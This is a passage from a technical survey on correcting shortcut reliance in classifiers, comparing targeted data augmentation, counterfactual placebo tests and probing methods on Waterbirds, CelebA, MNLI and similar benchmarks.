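In a related experiment, Jain and colleagues added 100 real images per class to CIFAR-10, chosen either at random, by the model's low confidence, or with their linear classifiers. Choosing with the linear classifiers again helped most on the hard images, averaged over ten runs. A random sample of real images is a particularly clean control because it has no generator style or editing errors.

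### SafeFix and the choice of untargeted baseline

SafeFix looks for rare attributes on which a classifier does badly. It then redraws training photographs with those attributes while keeping their outlines, and uses a vision-language model to reject failed edits. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SafeFix*, tested it on a CelebA task, predicting whether a person wears lipstick. The attributes for the two networks below were red hair, brown skin and a sad expression. The validation accuracies are for 1,000 images added to 80,000 real ones:

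| Images added | ResNet-18 | ViT-B/16 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 90.68 | 85.07 |
| Class-level prompts | 90.87 | 85.65 |
| Prompts with failure-prone attributes | 90.93 | 87.60 |
| Mask-ControlNet, untargeted | 90.81 | 87.45 |
| SafeFix | 91.69 | 87.65 |

The strongest untargeted method available is a better baseline than the simplest prompt, which can make targeting appear more important than it is. Class-level prompts achieved about a fifth of SafeFix's gain on either network. Mask-ControlNet, which generates varied faces without targeting weaknesses, achieved 92 percent of the gain on ViT-B/16. With 10,000 added images, it outperformed SafeFix, 87.88 percent to 87.08.

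On ResNet-18, where SafeFix did lead, the method of producing images mattered at least as much as the choice of attributes. Generating images from text prompts with failure-prone attributes added 0.25 points. Basing the images on real photographs raised the gain to 0.67 points, and filtering the generated images raised it to 1.01. To isolate the effect of targeting, Xu and colleagues would have to run common or irrelevant attributes through the same full pipeline.

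One experiment with a CLIP-based classifier came close to a placebo comparison. The classifier did badly on faces with yellow hair but not on faces with red hair, though both were rare. Adding yellow-haired faces raised accuracy on that group by 5.14 points, while adding red-haired faces lowered accuracy on red hair by 0.81 points. Overall accuracy rose by a similar amount either way. The diagnosis thus mattered for accuracy on the group in question, but apparently not for overall accuracy. A full placebo comparison would test both versions of the classifier, one with added yellow-haired faces and one with added red-haired faces, on yellow-haired faces.

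Xu and colleagues also argue that their gains are specific because accuracy on untargeted attributes hardly improves. In a ten-class subset of ImageNet, accuracy on pink objects rose from 69.90 to 74.76 percent, while accuracy on objects with rocks in the background stayed the same. The improvement on pink objects amounts to five images, from 72 to 77 correct out of 103. Xu and colleagues had also used these validation images to identify pink objects as a weakness, so the result has the same selection problem as Clarify's ImageNet phrases.

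### Random edits with two shortcuts

Alavi's variant of Waterbirds provides the clearest published comparison of selected and unselected edits. The background matches the label in 95 percent of training images, and an added watermark matches it in 90 percent. Because the images are composites of birds, landscapes and watermarks, a program can change one component exactly, without a generator. The selected edits randomize the background and the watermark in every training image. The random-edit arm has the same editing budget but applies one edit per image, drawn at random from six kinds.

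Worst-group accuracy, averaged over five seeds, was 66.5 percent for ERM, 76.3 percent with random edits and 98.2 percent with selected edits. Random edits therefore gained 9.8 points over ERM, or 31 percent of the 31.7-point gain from selected edits. Because random edits are not a placebo, that percentage can't be taken as the share of the gain due to generic robustness.

Two of the six kinds of edit in the random arm, changing the background and changing the watermark, are the right ones. Three are harmless (flipping, cropping and altering the colours). The sixth pastes in a bird of the other class but keeps the old label, which teaches the classifier something false. A simulated filter rejects 90 percent of these bird swaps and replaces them with other edits. As a result, about 39 percent of the images receive one of the right edits. Agreement with the label falls to about 86 percent for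 the background and 82 percent for the watermark, so the random arm partly applies the real correction in a weaker form.

Only 1.7 percent of the images have a swapped bird and a wrong label, but most of these show a combination that is very rare in the original data, a waterbird with both a misleading background and a misleading watermark. Most swaps create it by putting a waterbird into a landbird's picture, with the label "landbird". In the random arm, about three quarters of the training images with this combination are mislabelled.

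The test results fit this calculation. Alavi also tested the models on images in which a bird of the other class replaced the original, so that both shortcuts pointed to the wrong answer. Accuracy on these images was 58.8 percent with ERM, 45.8 percent with random edits, and 97.0 percent with selected edits. Random edits lowered accuracy here even though they had raised worst-group accuracy.

The two measures diverge because they mix the classes differently. Alavi defines a group by which shortcuts are misleading, not by the class of the bird, so 79 percent of the birds in each group are landbirds. On the images with swapped birds, 79 percent are waterbirds. Combining the two scores gives approximate accuracies for each class when both shortcuts mislead:

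| Training | Landbirds | Waterbirds |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 69 | 56 |
| Random edits | 87 | 35 |
| Selected edits | 99 | 97 |

Random edits therefore made the classifier better at landbirds and much worse at waterbirds. A classifier that always answered "landbird" would score 78.9 percent in every group, more than the random arm's 76.3 percent. Much of the apparent generic gain may be a shift towards the common class, so the random arm doesn't measure how much editing helps in general. The comparison lacks a proper control, which would be training with only flips, crops and colour changes.

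The experiment does show how much selecting and checking edits can achieve together. Worst-group accuracy was 98.2 percent with both steps, but 85.6 percent when Alavi kept the selection procedure and skipped the audit that removes bird swaps. Methods that use true group labels reached at most 89.6 percent. This is the strongest result here in favour of targeting, and it comes from a dataset where edits change exactly what they are supposed to.

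### Limits of targeted augmentation

Targeting was much less useful in Alavi's experiments on text. A language model rewrote MNLI sentence pairs according to 12 instructions, such as reducing the overlap in words or adding a negation, while trying to preserve the label. Some runs used all 12 kinds of rewrite equally and others selected kinds by their effect on the model. The test was HANS, which penalizes reliance on word overlap:

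| Training of BERT | Steps | HANS accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | 59.0 |
| All rewrites | 4,000 | 59.4 |
| All rewrites | 12,000 | 63.3 |
| Selected rewrites | 4,000 | 57.2 |
| Selected rewrites | 12,000 | 62.4 |

Selection added nothing when both versions trained for the same number of steps, but it would have seemed to add three points if the selected version had trained for 12,000 steps and the unselected one for 4,000. Controls for augmentation therefore need to match the number of training steps as well as the number of images.

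Another version in the same study unintentionally served as a placebo control. It derived its own rewrites from the model's mistakes, but in every run the features it confirmed were mainly stylistic, such as complex sentences, and none concerned word overlap or negation. Accuracy on HANS still rose to 62.9 percent. The gain could come from the varied rewrites or from the 12,000 additional training steps, which the ERM model did not get. Continuing to train the ERM model on the original sentences would separate these two explanations.

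Counterfactual training data can also make a model worse. Alavi cites work by Joshi and He that found such data ineffective or harmful in some cases, and reports an example. An automatic search first selected rewrites with longer second sentences, and training on them lowered HANS accuracy from 59.0 to 56.6 percent. Accuracy recovered only as the search added other kinds of rewrite. One explanation is that a model that can no longer use one cue relies more on cues the edits leave unchanged. Mistakes in the edits are another possible cause, since a second model disagreed with the labels of this first kind of rewrite more often than with those of any other.

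Alavi retrained the last layer on 20,000 CelebA face images with generated edits, and worst-group accuracy fell from 44.8 to 35.0 percent. Retraining on the same images without edits gave 43.5 percent, so the edits caused most of the drop. Without this no-edit control, the drop might have been attributed to retraining.

Generated images may fail to beat simpler methods even when removing a shortcut is not the goal. In *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains*, Zhang, Hussing and colleagues (2026) compared several generators on five injury-recognition tasks using photographs of disaster exercises. They had only 362 real images and expanded the training set to 2,000 per class. No generator consistently beat AugMix, a standard method that distorts and blends copies of the real images.

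Comparing the results with the original data alone would be misleading. Without augmentation, the classifiers always predicted the most common class. Expanding each class to 2,000 images also balances the classes, so a generator could beat that baseline without producing useful pictures. Zhang and colleagues therefore also compared against copied images and AugMix. They found that many generated pictures were clean, simplified examples that were easier to classify than real photographs. This matters for shortcut corrections because the cases missing from the training data are the hard ones. But medical photographs of this kind differ greatly from the images generators usually learn from, so the result may not carry over to birds or faces.

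### Test images from a different source

A correction can also look better than it is if the same generator produced the training and test images. The classifier may learn how that generator draws waterbirds on land, and so improve much more on new pictures in the same style than on photographs. Gao and colleagues describe a system by Wiles and colleagues that finds a model's weaknesses by generating test pictures from captions of its errors. Such pictures can reveal failures, but they are not an independent test of a classifier trained on the same generator's output.

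The AdaVision results show how much the image source can matter, even for real photographs. The gain on repaired topics was 18.6 points on new LAION-5B images and 13.9 on images from Google. The Google images may have been easier at the start, which could explain part of the difference, but the proportion of errors removed also fell, from 68 to 60 percent. The advantage over a control trained on generic images changed less, from 8.7 to 7.7 points, because those images also came from LAION-5B. A control matched on source therefore corrects for some of the inflation that comes from training and testing on the same source.

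In Alavi's text experiments, a model trained for 4,000 steps on selected rewrites changed its answer on 8.6 percent of test rewrites made with the same 12 kinds of instruction, compared with 10.9 percent under ERM. But on HANS, whose sentences come from a different source, the model was no better than ERM and possibly worse, scoring 57.2 percent compared with 59.0 percent.

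## Testing with held-out counterfactual pairs

To find out whether a correction made the classifier use the background less, an experimenter can give the old and new models pictures of the same bird on a lake and in a forest, and compare how much each model's output changes. The two pictures form a counterfactual pair, meaning an input and a copy that differs only in the described feature, here the background. Accuracy on images from another source does not directly measure how much the classifier uses the background.

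### The test step by step

The experimenter starts with inputs that neither model saw in training and that nobody used to write the description. For Waterbirds, these should include each kind of bird on each background.

An editor, such as a generative model or a program that pastes backgrounds, makes two edited copies of each input. The real edit switches the described feature, for instance from a lake to a forest. The placebo edit uses the same tool on the same part of the picture but keeps the feature's value, for instance by replacing one lake with another.

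The experimenter then checks that the background changed from water to land in the real edit and stayed water in the placebo edit, and that the bird is still the same bird in both. Failed edits are discarded before either model is run, so that both models are tested on the same inputs.

Both models then classify the original and the two copies. For each edit, the shift is the drop in the logit of the class that the original background favours. With a bird on a lake, it is how far the score for "waterbird" falls. (Logits are better than probabilities here because a confident model's probabilities barely move.) Let *R* be the average shift under real edits and *P* the average under placebo edits, with subscript 0 for the old model and 1 for the new one. Then

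change in reliance = (*R*₁ − *P*₁) − (*R*₀ − *P*₀)

A negative result means that the new model relies less on the feature. Here is a constructed example, in logits:

| Model | *R*, real edits | *P*, placebo edits | *R* − *P* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old model | 5.0 | 1.0 | 4.0 |
| After correction 1 | 1.3 | 0.9 | 0.4 |
| After correction 2 | 4.2 | 0.2 | 4.0 |

Correction 1 reduced reliance on the kind of background by 3.6. Correction 2 also lowered the response to real edits, from 5.0 to 4.2, but the response to placebo edits fell by the same amount. After Correction 2, the model was less sensitive to edited pictures in general but relied on the kind of background as much as before.

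This formula uses signed shifts, although reliance was defined earlier as an average of absolute values, because random side effects of editing cancel out in a signed average. In an average of absolute values, they add a lot to *P* but hardly anything to a large *R*, so subtracting *P* would understate strong reliance. If a feature's effect has no consistent direction, the experimenter can average squared shifts instead. The subtraction is then correct as long as the side effects average zero and are independent of the feature's effect.

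The calculation gives one number per input, and resampling the inputs gives a confidence interval for the average. As with the placebo controls, the experimenter should also repeat the training with several seeds. Swapping the bird instead of the background shows whether the corrected model still responds to the core feature. Repeating the calculation for a model corrected with a placebo description shows how much of the reduction depended on the description's content.

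### How UNMASK edits and checks sentences

Ravuru and Srivastava carried out most of these steps for text. In *UNMASK*, each suspected feature is a line of code that returns true or false for any input. For example, the line for high word overlap divides the number of words two sentences share by the number of distinct words in both, and returns true if the result exceeds 0.4. This makes the first check exact, because an edit has removed the feature if the code then returns false.

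GPT-4o writes the edits, with instructions to preserve the relation between the sentences and to do more than substitute synonyms. Qwen3-32B then labels the edited sentences without seeing the intended label. If its label differs from the intended one or the feature is still there, GPT-4o gets feedback and tries again, up to three times. Because the two models come from different families, Qwen3-32B is less likely to favour GPT-4o's output or share its mistakes.

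For each accepted edit, Ravuru and Srivastava calculate how much the model's probability for the associated label changed. A paired t-test divides the average change by its standard error, which is the standard deviation of the changes divided by the square root of the number of pairs. The test compares each sentence with its own edited copy, so differences in difficulty between sentences cancel out.

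A judge of this kind makes mistakes. On 1,350 sentence pairs from a collection chosen for disagreement among human annotators, Qwen3-32B agreed with the human majority 80.3 percent of the time. A human reviewer also checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 98 removed the feature and 94 kept the label intact (49 of 50 online comments and 45 of 50 MNLI pairs). The five MNLI failures were borderline, such as an edit that softened "never" to "rarely".

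Even a few edits that change the correct label can distort the average shift. If one edit in ten turns a contradiction into a neutral pair and the model responds to the change, its probability for "contradiction" correctly drops, perhaps by 80 points, which adds 8 points to the average shift. The average shifts for the MNLI features were between about 7 and 15 points. Borderline cases should add much less than 8 points, but the features with the smallest shifts need a larger audit.

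A test with too few pairs can also miss a feature that a model uses. *UNMASK*, using 27 original sentence pairs, did not count the pairing of "always" or "every" with "never" or "no" as a feature that either model used. The shift averaged 7.4 points, well over the required 3, but varied too much between pairs to be significant. By a standard power calculation, the test would need about 120 pairs to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a shift like this at the study's threshold of *p* < 0.01. The result is therefore inconclusive, and the models may be using this feature.

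*UNMASK* has no placebo edits and compares the average change with zero. That would be a serious problem if any rewording by GPT-4o lowered the model's confidence, especially since the original sentences came from the training data, on which a model can be unusually confident. Two results suggest that this effect is small: removing one of the negation patterns from 78 sentence pairs left RoBERTa's probabilities almost unchanged, and editing sentiment words in film reviews moved BERT's by less than a point. Testing plain paraphrases that keep the feature would show whether rewording alone lowers confidence.

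Ravuru and Srivastava deliberately kept the edited sentences out of retraining. A model trained on them might adapt to GPT-4o's writing style. Its smaller shifts on similar edits would then reflect both that adaptation and reduced use of the feature, which would leave accuracy as the only measure.

### Reliance and accuracy came apart

With the pairs held back, Ravuru and Srivastava could measure how much several corrections reduced BERT's average shift on MNLI. The groups for worst-group accuracy combine the three labels with the presence or absence of negation in the second sentence. The figures are averages over three runs:

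| Training | Reduction in average shift (%) | Standard deviation | Worst-group accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | – | – | 62.1 |
| DFR, last layer only | 62.3 | 6.3 | 37.9 |
| DFR, whole network | 61.9 | 5.9 | 68.6 |
| Product of experts | 51.7 | 22.8 | 71.3 |

The two versions of DFR reduced the shift by the same amount, but their worst-group accuracies differ by more than 30 points. The worst group has only 87 examples, all neutral sentence pairs with a negation. ERM got about 54 of them right and last-layer DFR about 33, a drop much larger than the variation between runs. Judging last-layer DFR therefore requires both measures, because it reduced the shift but lowered worst-group accuracy.

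Both would have missed a likely explanation. Last-layer DFR also lost 3.4 points of ordinary accuracy on MNLI, so it was worse at the task overall. Its smaller shifts may come partly from lower confidence, as with the earlier classifier whose responses to bird and background were both halved. Ravuru and Srivastava think a final layer on a frozen network is too limited to reweight patterns spread over three labels. To tell reduced reliance on the shortcut from lower confidence, they would have had to measure responses to edits that change the right answer, both before and after the correction.

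The product of experts looks better on both measures, and it raised accuracy on HANS from 52.4 to 63.8 percent. But its reduction in the shift varied so much across the three runs that a 95 percent interval extends from −5 to 108 percent, which is compatible with no reduction. For last-layer DFR, the interval runs from 47 to 78 percent.

These percentages are only upper limits on each feature's effect, because the edits removed co-occurring features together. In a stricter test on CivilComments, the editor removed one feature and kept the others. Removing interjections along with other features lowered BERT's probability of "toxic" by 24 points, but removing only the interjections had no significant effect (*p* = 0.068). If a correction names one feature, the experimenter needs edits that remove only that feature, because the effect of removing several together could shrink when the model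 stops using one of the others.

Feature selection can also exaggerate a reduction. The average covers features that shifted significantly under ERM, and some of those shifts will have been large partly by chance. If researchers use the same pairs to select features and measure the change, the shifts will tend to shrink after any retraining. Selecting features on one half of the pairs and measuring the change on the other half avoids this.

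### Why a small pixel change is not a placebo

Alavi's experiments used a poorly chosen placebo. To confirm a suspected shortcut, Alavi edited 100 images per class that the model had classified with very high scores and 100 on which it had done badly. The placebo was two harmless changes, a slight blur and a brightness change of up to 10 percent, and the edits had to move the logits more than these did.

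Alavi then ran this test on same-operation placebos, which replaced a background with another of the same type, moved a watermark without removing it, or exchanged an object for another of the same kind. The test wrongly confirmed 10 of the 30 placebos, so replacing one forest with another could count as evidence that the model relied on forests.

The choice of images explains this. An exceptionally high score comes partly from accidents of the picture, such as the pattern of a particular tree, and almost any large edit removes them. The lowest scores tend to rise for the same reason. Changing the brightness leaves the accidents in place, so it does not measure how much of the shift they cause. Choosing test inputs independently of the model's scores would largely avoid the problem, and a placebo edit of the same size measures what remains.

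When Alavi also required real edits to beat same-operation placebos, none of the false confirmations remained, and all 34 tests of real edits in the first round still succeeded. In a further check with 64 placebo tests, 14 were confirmed under the original rule and none under the new one. Alavi added the new rule after seeing the main results, so these numbers are a check on the procedure, not a planned test. The new rule may also be stricter than necessary, since about six of the 128 individual comparisons in the 64-test check should have had *p*-values below 0.05 by chance, and none did.

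Placebos matter most after a correction, when the real effect is small. In one Waterbirds run before correction, switching the backgrounds of high-scoring images lowered the logit by 8.7 on average, compared with 1.9 for placebos. After retraining, 9 of 28 shortcuts that training had already covered still passed the original rule, which didn't use placebos. Their shifts were 0.5 to 1.6 logits, about the size of a placebo's, and none passed the placebo rule. Without placebos, a researcher would have concluded that the corrections had left about a third of the shortcuts partly in place.

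### Generated edits that fail

The formula assumes that real edits switch the described feature and placebo edits don't. Generated edits often break both assumptions. In Alavi's pipeline, most accepted edits left the background type unchanged, though some, such as adding a sailboat, were never meant to change it.

If real edits change the background in a share *q*ᵣ of cases and placebo edits in a share *q*ₚ, then *R* − *P* contains only *q*ᵣ − *q*ₚ of the background's effect. For the edits that added a suspected feature to Waterbirds images, the shares were 25 and 15 percent, so *R* − *P* would contain about a tenth of the effect. In the Waterbirds variant with watermarks, the shares were 14 and 17 percent, so *R* − *P* could have the wrong sign.

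Dividing the result by *q*ᵣ − *q*ₚ would correct the average if edits failed at random, but if the difference is 0.1, it would also multiply the error by ten. It is better to discard failed edits, which requires a reliable way to recognise them. A general vision-language model is not reliable enough. In a pilot with hand-written instructions for switching the background, such a model accepted 92.5 percent of the Waterbirds edits, but a detector trained to recognise the backgrounds found the intended one in only 53 percent of the accepted pictures.

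An edit can also damage the core feature, and this risk depends heavily on the editor. InstructPix2Pix, which redraws the whole picture from an instruction, altered the object in 75 to 81 percent of the pilot edits. The judge still accepted many of them, and 64 percent of the accepted Waterbirds pictures had an altered bird. A shift measured on those pictures would reflect changes to the bird as well as the background. When Alavi let an editor paint only outside the object's outline, no accepted picture in the pilot had an altered object.

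The judge may itself rely on the shortcut under test. CLIP, the judge in another of Alavi's experiments, had a worst-group accuracy of only 71.0 percent on Waterbirds. A judge that relies on water backgrounds to recognise waterbirds will reject good pictures of waterbirds in forests, which are the pictures most likely to change the classifier's answer. The remaining pairs would then understate how much the classifier relies on the background. People should therefore inspect a sample of the rejected edits as well as the accepted ones. A small sample is not enough, because even if 50 edits show no failures, the true failure rate could be as high as 5.8 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

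### How redundant shortcuts hide from the test

An experimenter who counts changed decisions can miss a model's reliance on a shortcut even when the pair is valid, as in Alavi's experiment with eight redundant shortcuts. The shortcuts were artificial marks on pictures of cats and dogs, including a coloured patch, a tint and a border.

A simple calculation shows how extreme the effect can be. Let each shortcut add *s* to the score for the correct label when it agrees with the label and subtract *s* when it doesn't, and let the animal itself contribute *c*, which is positive but less than 2*s*. Switching one shortcut changes the decision only if the other seven nearly cancel out, which happens when exactly four of them are misleading. If each shortcut agrees with the label 95 percent of the time, independently of the others, the chance of this is

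35 × 0.05⁴ × 0.95³ ≈ 0.0002

or about one image in 5,000. Yet switching any one of the shortcuts moves the logit by 2*s* on every image.

On UrbanCars, Alavi's ERM model lost 8.3 points of accuracy when only the background was misleading, 10.1 when only the co-occurring object was, and 61.4 when both were. A correction for the background alone could therefore seem to have little to fix if the co-occurring object in the test images always agrees with the label. The pairs should include some in which the shortcut the correction doesn't describe agrees with the label and others in which it conflicts.

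### Background swaps after standard corrections

Where decisions do change, counting them is informative. For Waterbirds, Alavi replaced the background behind each test bird exactly and recorded how many predictions changed. PEEL is Alavi's own method, which trains on images with swapped backgrounds:

| Training | Worst-group accuracy (%) | Predictions changed by a background swap (%) |
|---|---|---|
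| ERM | 74.1 | 13.1 |
| IRM | 77.1 | 15.7 |
| JTT | 80.6 | 12.9 |
| Group DRO | 86.3 | 9.6 |
| PEEL, last layer only | 87.7 | 3.4 |
| DFR | 92.2 | 8.4 |
| PEEL | 94.0 | 1.5 |

JTT gained 6.5 points of worst-group accuracy, but background swaps changed as many of its decisions as they did under ERM. This is the pattern to expect from generic robustness. IRM became both more accurate on the worst group and more sensitive to the background. Group DRO reduced the number of changed decisions by about a quarter, and DFR by about a third. PEEL with only the last layer retrained was less accurate than DFR on the worst group but had fewer than half as many changed decisions.

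The group accuracies could not have revealed that 8.4 percent of DFR's decisions changed. DFR was right on 92 to 94 percent of the images in every group, and the formula of Fawkes and Evans shows that those accuracies are compatible with anything from about 2 to about 14 percent of decisions changing.

PEEL's low numbers need some caution because its training used the same kind of swap as the test, so the model may have become used to such edits, as with the rewritten sentences. Its high accuracy on the ordinary test images makes that less of a worry here. The comparison also lacks placebo swaps, so some of the changed decisions may involve birds so near the decision threshold that any new background would have changed the result.

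### Natural, composited and generated pairs

The background swaps in Waterbirds work so well because the pictures consist of separate layers. Other data require a compromise between three ways of obtaining pairs:

| Kind of pair | What stays fixed | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Natural | Only what the matching controls | Other differences between the inputs |
| Composited | The object's own pixels | Visible edges and implausible scenes |
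| Generated | Whatever the editor preserves | Failed edits and altered objects |

Natural pairs are existing inputs with and without the feature. They contain no traces of editing, but they can make a model seem to rely on the feature more than it does. Ravuru and Srivastava used such a comparison to screen features before editing anything. They took examples in which a feature pointed to the wrong label and checked whether the model chose that label more often than it did on examples without the feature. All ten MNLI features passed for RoBERTa, but only six passed the test with edited sentences. Some of the other four may have failed because there were too few pairs, but at least one showed no sign of an effect.

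Composited pairs give the cleanest comparison when an outline of the object is available. Their artificial look is harmless on Waterbirds because the training images are also composites, but a classifier trained on ordinary photographs may react to the cut edges. Placebo composites, which have the same edges but a background of the original type, show how strongly it reacts to the edges.

Generated pairs can cover features that can't be cut out, such as a beard or the wording of a sentence. For backgrounds, a useful hybrid combines generation with cutting and pasting. Wang and Lu (2026), in *Inference Dynamics*, needed to put dogs on new backgrounds, but their dataset had no separate layers. They had two segmentation models outline each dog and kept the outline only if the two largely agreed. A generator then erased the dog from a second photograph, a detector checked that no animal remained,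 and a program pasted the first dog's original pixels onto the result. The generator could not damage the core feature because it never altered the pasted dog.

They also set their quality checks before seeing any results. In composited pairs, pixels outside the edited area could differ by at most 1/255 of the brightness range on average. They visually audited 100 pairs for each dataset and method, and would have revised the method and repeated the audit if more than five had failed. Setting such rules in advance prevents an experimenter from discarding pairs because the models' responses to them are inconvenient.

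### Removing a cue inside the network

Wang and Lu used their pairs for a different kind of experiment. They report that image classifiers keep using visual cues after the cues have been removed. This could mean that editing the input is not enough, but that depends on what they removed and where.

They ran a trained classifier on both pictures of a pair. In most of their Waterbirds experiments, the second picture had a background of the opposite type. At one layer of the network, they took the internal values at the positions of the original background and replaced them with the values from the second picture. The remaining layers then computed a prediction from this mixture. The measure of success was

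*W* = (*z* − *z*ₘ) / (*z* − *z*₂)

where *z* is the logit of the predicted class for the original picture, *z*₂ the logit of that class for the second picture, and *z*ₘ its logit for the mixture. If the logit is 6 for the original, 2 for the second picture and 5 for the mixture, *W* is 0.25, so the replacement undid a quarter of the background's effect.

Wang and Lu repeated this at every block of a ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. Early replacements undid most of the effect, but late ones did little. They call it "lock-in" when *W* stays at or below 0.2 for three consecutive blocks. Lock-in occurred in 86 to 93 percent of pairs on Waterbirds and UrbanCars, and typically began around 60 percent of the way through the network.

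The original picture still contained the cue throughout. Before a late replacement, earlier layers had already carried information about the background to other positions, including the bird's. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a classifier responds to something absent from its input, and replacing the background in the picture itself still removes its whole effect. For the transformer, the method also builds in some lock-in, because such models usually compute their answer from a summary position that the replacement doesn't change. A replacement after the last block therefore can't affect the answer.

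The study also compares standard corrections using a "cue residual", which is meant to be lower when less of the cue's influence remains. On Waterbirds, it was 0.89 for ERM, 0.68 for JTT, 0.64 for Group DRO and 0.61 for DFR. The order of Group DRO and DFR matches Alavi's count of changed decisions, but JTT does much better here. Alavi used a shortened version of JTT with lower accuracy, which may explain the difference. The absolute values are hard to interpret because the published formula compares a corrected prediction with the uncorrected one, so an uncorrected ERM model should score exactly 1, not 0.89.

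Wang and Lu kept only pairs in which switching or removing the cue lowered the logit by at least 0.5, because they wanted to follow the influence of cues that mattered. This filter would be a mistake in a test of reliance. After a successful correction, many pairs should show almost no shift, and discarding them would remove the evidence that the correction worked.

Replacing a feature's internal values at its original location in a late layer can leave the prediction almost unchanged even if the model relies heavily on the feature. Valid edits of the input are therefore a better way to check a correction, because a small response to them is evidence of low reliance.

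## Probing for what remains of the feature

Counterfactual pairs show how a classifier responds to the background, but not how much information about the background its network still contains. An experimenter can test this by training a probe, a small and usually linear classifier that predicts a feature from the network's internal representation. This representation is the list of numbers the network computes from each input. For Waterbirds, the probe would predict whether the background is land or water. The network's weights don't change while the probe is trained.

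A probe's accuracy is easy to overinterpret. Most classifiers end in a linear layer that computes a logit *w* · *z* from the representation *z* and the layer's weights *w*. Suppose that swapping the background moves the representation from *z* to *z* + Δ. Three claims about the background are then possible:

- The representation encodes it: Δ is consistent enough for a probe to detect.
- The output layer draws on it: *w* · Δ is not zero.
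- The decision changes with it: *w* · Δ is large enough to push the logit across zero.

A probe tests only whether the representation encodes the background.

### Why last-layer retraining leaves a probe unchanged

Many corrections leave the representation unchanged. Clarify trains a linear layer on frozen CLIP features, and DFR replaces the last layer of a trained network. A probe on the representation gives the same result before and after such a correction, whether or not the correction worked.

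For example, let *z* have two entries, one for the bird and one for the background, each +1 or −1. Their weights are 1 and 2 before the correction, and 1 and 0.2 afterwards. Swapping the background therefore moves the logit by 4 before the correction and by 0.4 afterwards. A probe on *z* can still predict the background without error after the correction, because only the weights changed.

The experimenter therefore has to examine the weights. This is simple with counterfactual pairs, since *w* multiplied by the average Δ is exactly the average signed logit shift. Without pairs, the experimenter can compare *w* with CLIP's text vector for "water background", because CLIP's text and image vectors share a space. This comparison is reliable only to the extent that the text vector matches the real Δ.

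### Reading the output weights with BEE

Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues (2024), in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, turned this comparison into a method for finding shortcuts, called BEE. They set each class's weights to the text vector of the class name and then train the linear layer, so that the weights drift towards whatever helps to predict the label. Candidate concepts come from captions of the training images, and a language model removes those that name a class. The score of concept *c* for class *k* is

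*w*ₖ · *t*꜀ − minⱼ (*w*ⱼ · *t*꜀)

where *t*꜀ is the concept's text vector and the minimum runs over all classes. BEE keeps the highest-scoring concepts.

On ImageNet, BEE linked firemen to the class "fire truck". To check this, Păduraru and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures of a peafowl and 1,000 of a peafowl with firemen but no truck. The classifier recognised the peafowl in all of the first set but only 5.3 percent of the second, and it labelled 93.4 percent of the second set "fire truck". The accuracy of a separately trained ResNet-50 fell from 100 percent on the first set to 30.1 percent on the second.

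Adding shrimp to pictures of a Bernese mountain dog lowered accuracy from 99.8 to 10.6 percent, but only 37.2 percent of the answers were "American lobster", the class BEE had linked to shrimp. The model assigned about half of the pictures to other classes, so the more crowded scene probably caused part of the drop. Pictures of the dog with an unrelated dish would have been a useful control.

Since BEE doesn't need misclassified images, it can also work when the training data contain no exceptions to the shortcut. Păduraru and colleagues created this situation by removing the minority groups from three datasets. In Waterbirds, this leaves one group per class, so Group DRO has no exceptions to give more weight to. They then added a penalty that makes all class weights equally similar to each concept BEE had found. As a placebo, they applied the same penalty to random concepts unrelated to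 the classes. The table shows worst-group accuracies in percent:

| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.2 | 9.6 | 18.6 |
| Group DRO | 38.9 | 8.1 | 18.7 |
| Penalty, random concepts | 46.6 | 9.4 | 19.1 |
| Penalty, BEE's concepts | 57.9 | 10.4 | 31.3 |

Group DRO at best matched ERM. On Waterbirds, the penalty gained 14.7 points over ERM with BEE's concepts, but only 3.4 with random concepts. On CivilComments, the gains were 12.7 and 0.5 points, respectively. This is good evidence that the content of the concepts mattered on these two datasets.

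The penalty barely helped on CelebA, although BEE had found the concept "man" on the full dataset. One possible reason is that the text vector for "man" captures little of what distinguishes photographs of men from those of women. Measuring the similarity between the weights and the text vector can't test this explanation, because the penalty directly reduces that similarity. An independent check would require swapping the feature in the images.

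### Debiased language models that encode more of the bias

Corrections that retrain the whole network change the representation, but not always in the expected direction. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021), in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible*, found that a shortcut was often easier to extract from a language model's representations after a correction than before.

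Their measure is description length, which Voita and Titov (2020) introduced for probes in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*. It counts the bits needed to send a yes-or-no feature of *N* inputs to someone who already has the representations. Without using the representations, this takes *N* bits. To shorten the message, the sender trains a probe on the first few values, uses its predictions to encode the next batch, retrains it on everything sent so far, and repeats. Each value encoded this way takes −log₂ *p* bits, where *p* is the probability that the probe gave to the true value. Compression is *N* divided by the total number of bits. A compression of 1 means that the representations did not shorten the message, and 4 means that they cut it to a quarter of its length. A feature that the probe can learn from fewer examples gets a higher score, even if the probe's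 final accuracy is the same.

Mendelson and Belinkov applied several corrections to BERT on MNLI, on SNLI, a similar dataset, and on FEVER, which contains factual claims with evidence. Like product of experts, the other corrections make the main model gain less from examples that a weak model already gets right. These are some of the results for word overlap on MNLI, averaged over five seeds:

| BERT model | Compression | Probe accuracy (%) | Accuracy on HANS where overlap misleads (%) |
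|---|---|---|---|
| Random weights | 1.4 | 59.7 | – |
| Pretrained only | 1.9 | 77.4 | – |
| Fine-tuned, uncorrected | 3.2 | 88.8 | 38.9 |
| Product of experts | 3.6 | 90.9 | 63.5 |
| Debiased focal loss | 4.8 | 93.6 | 75.3 |

All eight corrections tested on MNLI raised both compression and accuracy on HANS. Strengthening one of them, debiased focal loss, raised compression further. The pattern was weaker on FEVER, where compression of negation words rose only from 2.97 to between 3.00 and 3.31, and on SNLI, where two of seven corrections lowered the compression of word overlap while still improving accuracy on HANS.

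Across models, compression and robustness were positively correlated in six of seven combinations of dataset and shortcut, the exception being negation on MNLI (−0.26). Each correlation uses only six to eight models, and none would be statistically significant alone. The comparison with the uncorrected model is therefore the stronger evidence. It shows that probing can't rank these corrections, since the most successful correction on HANS would have ranked among the worst by probing.

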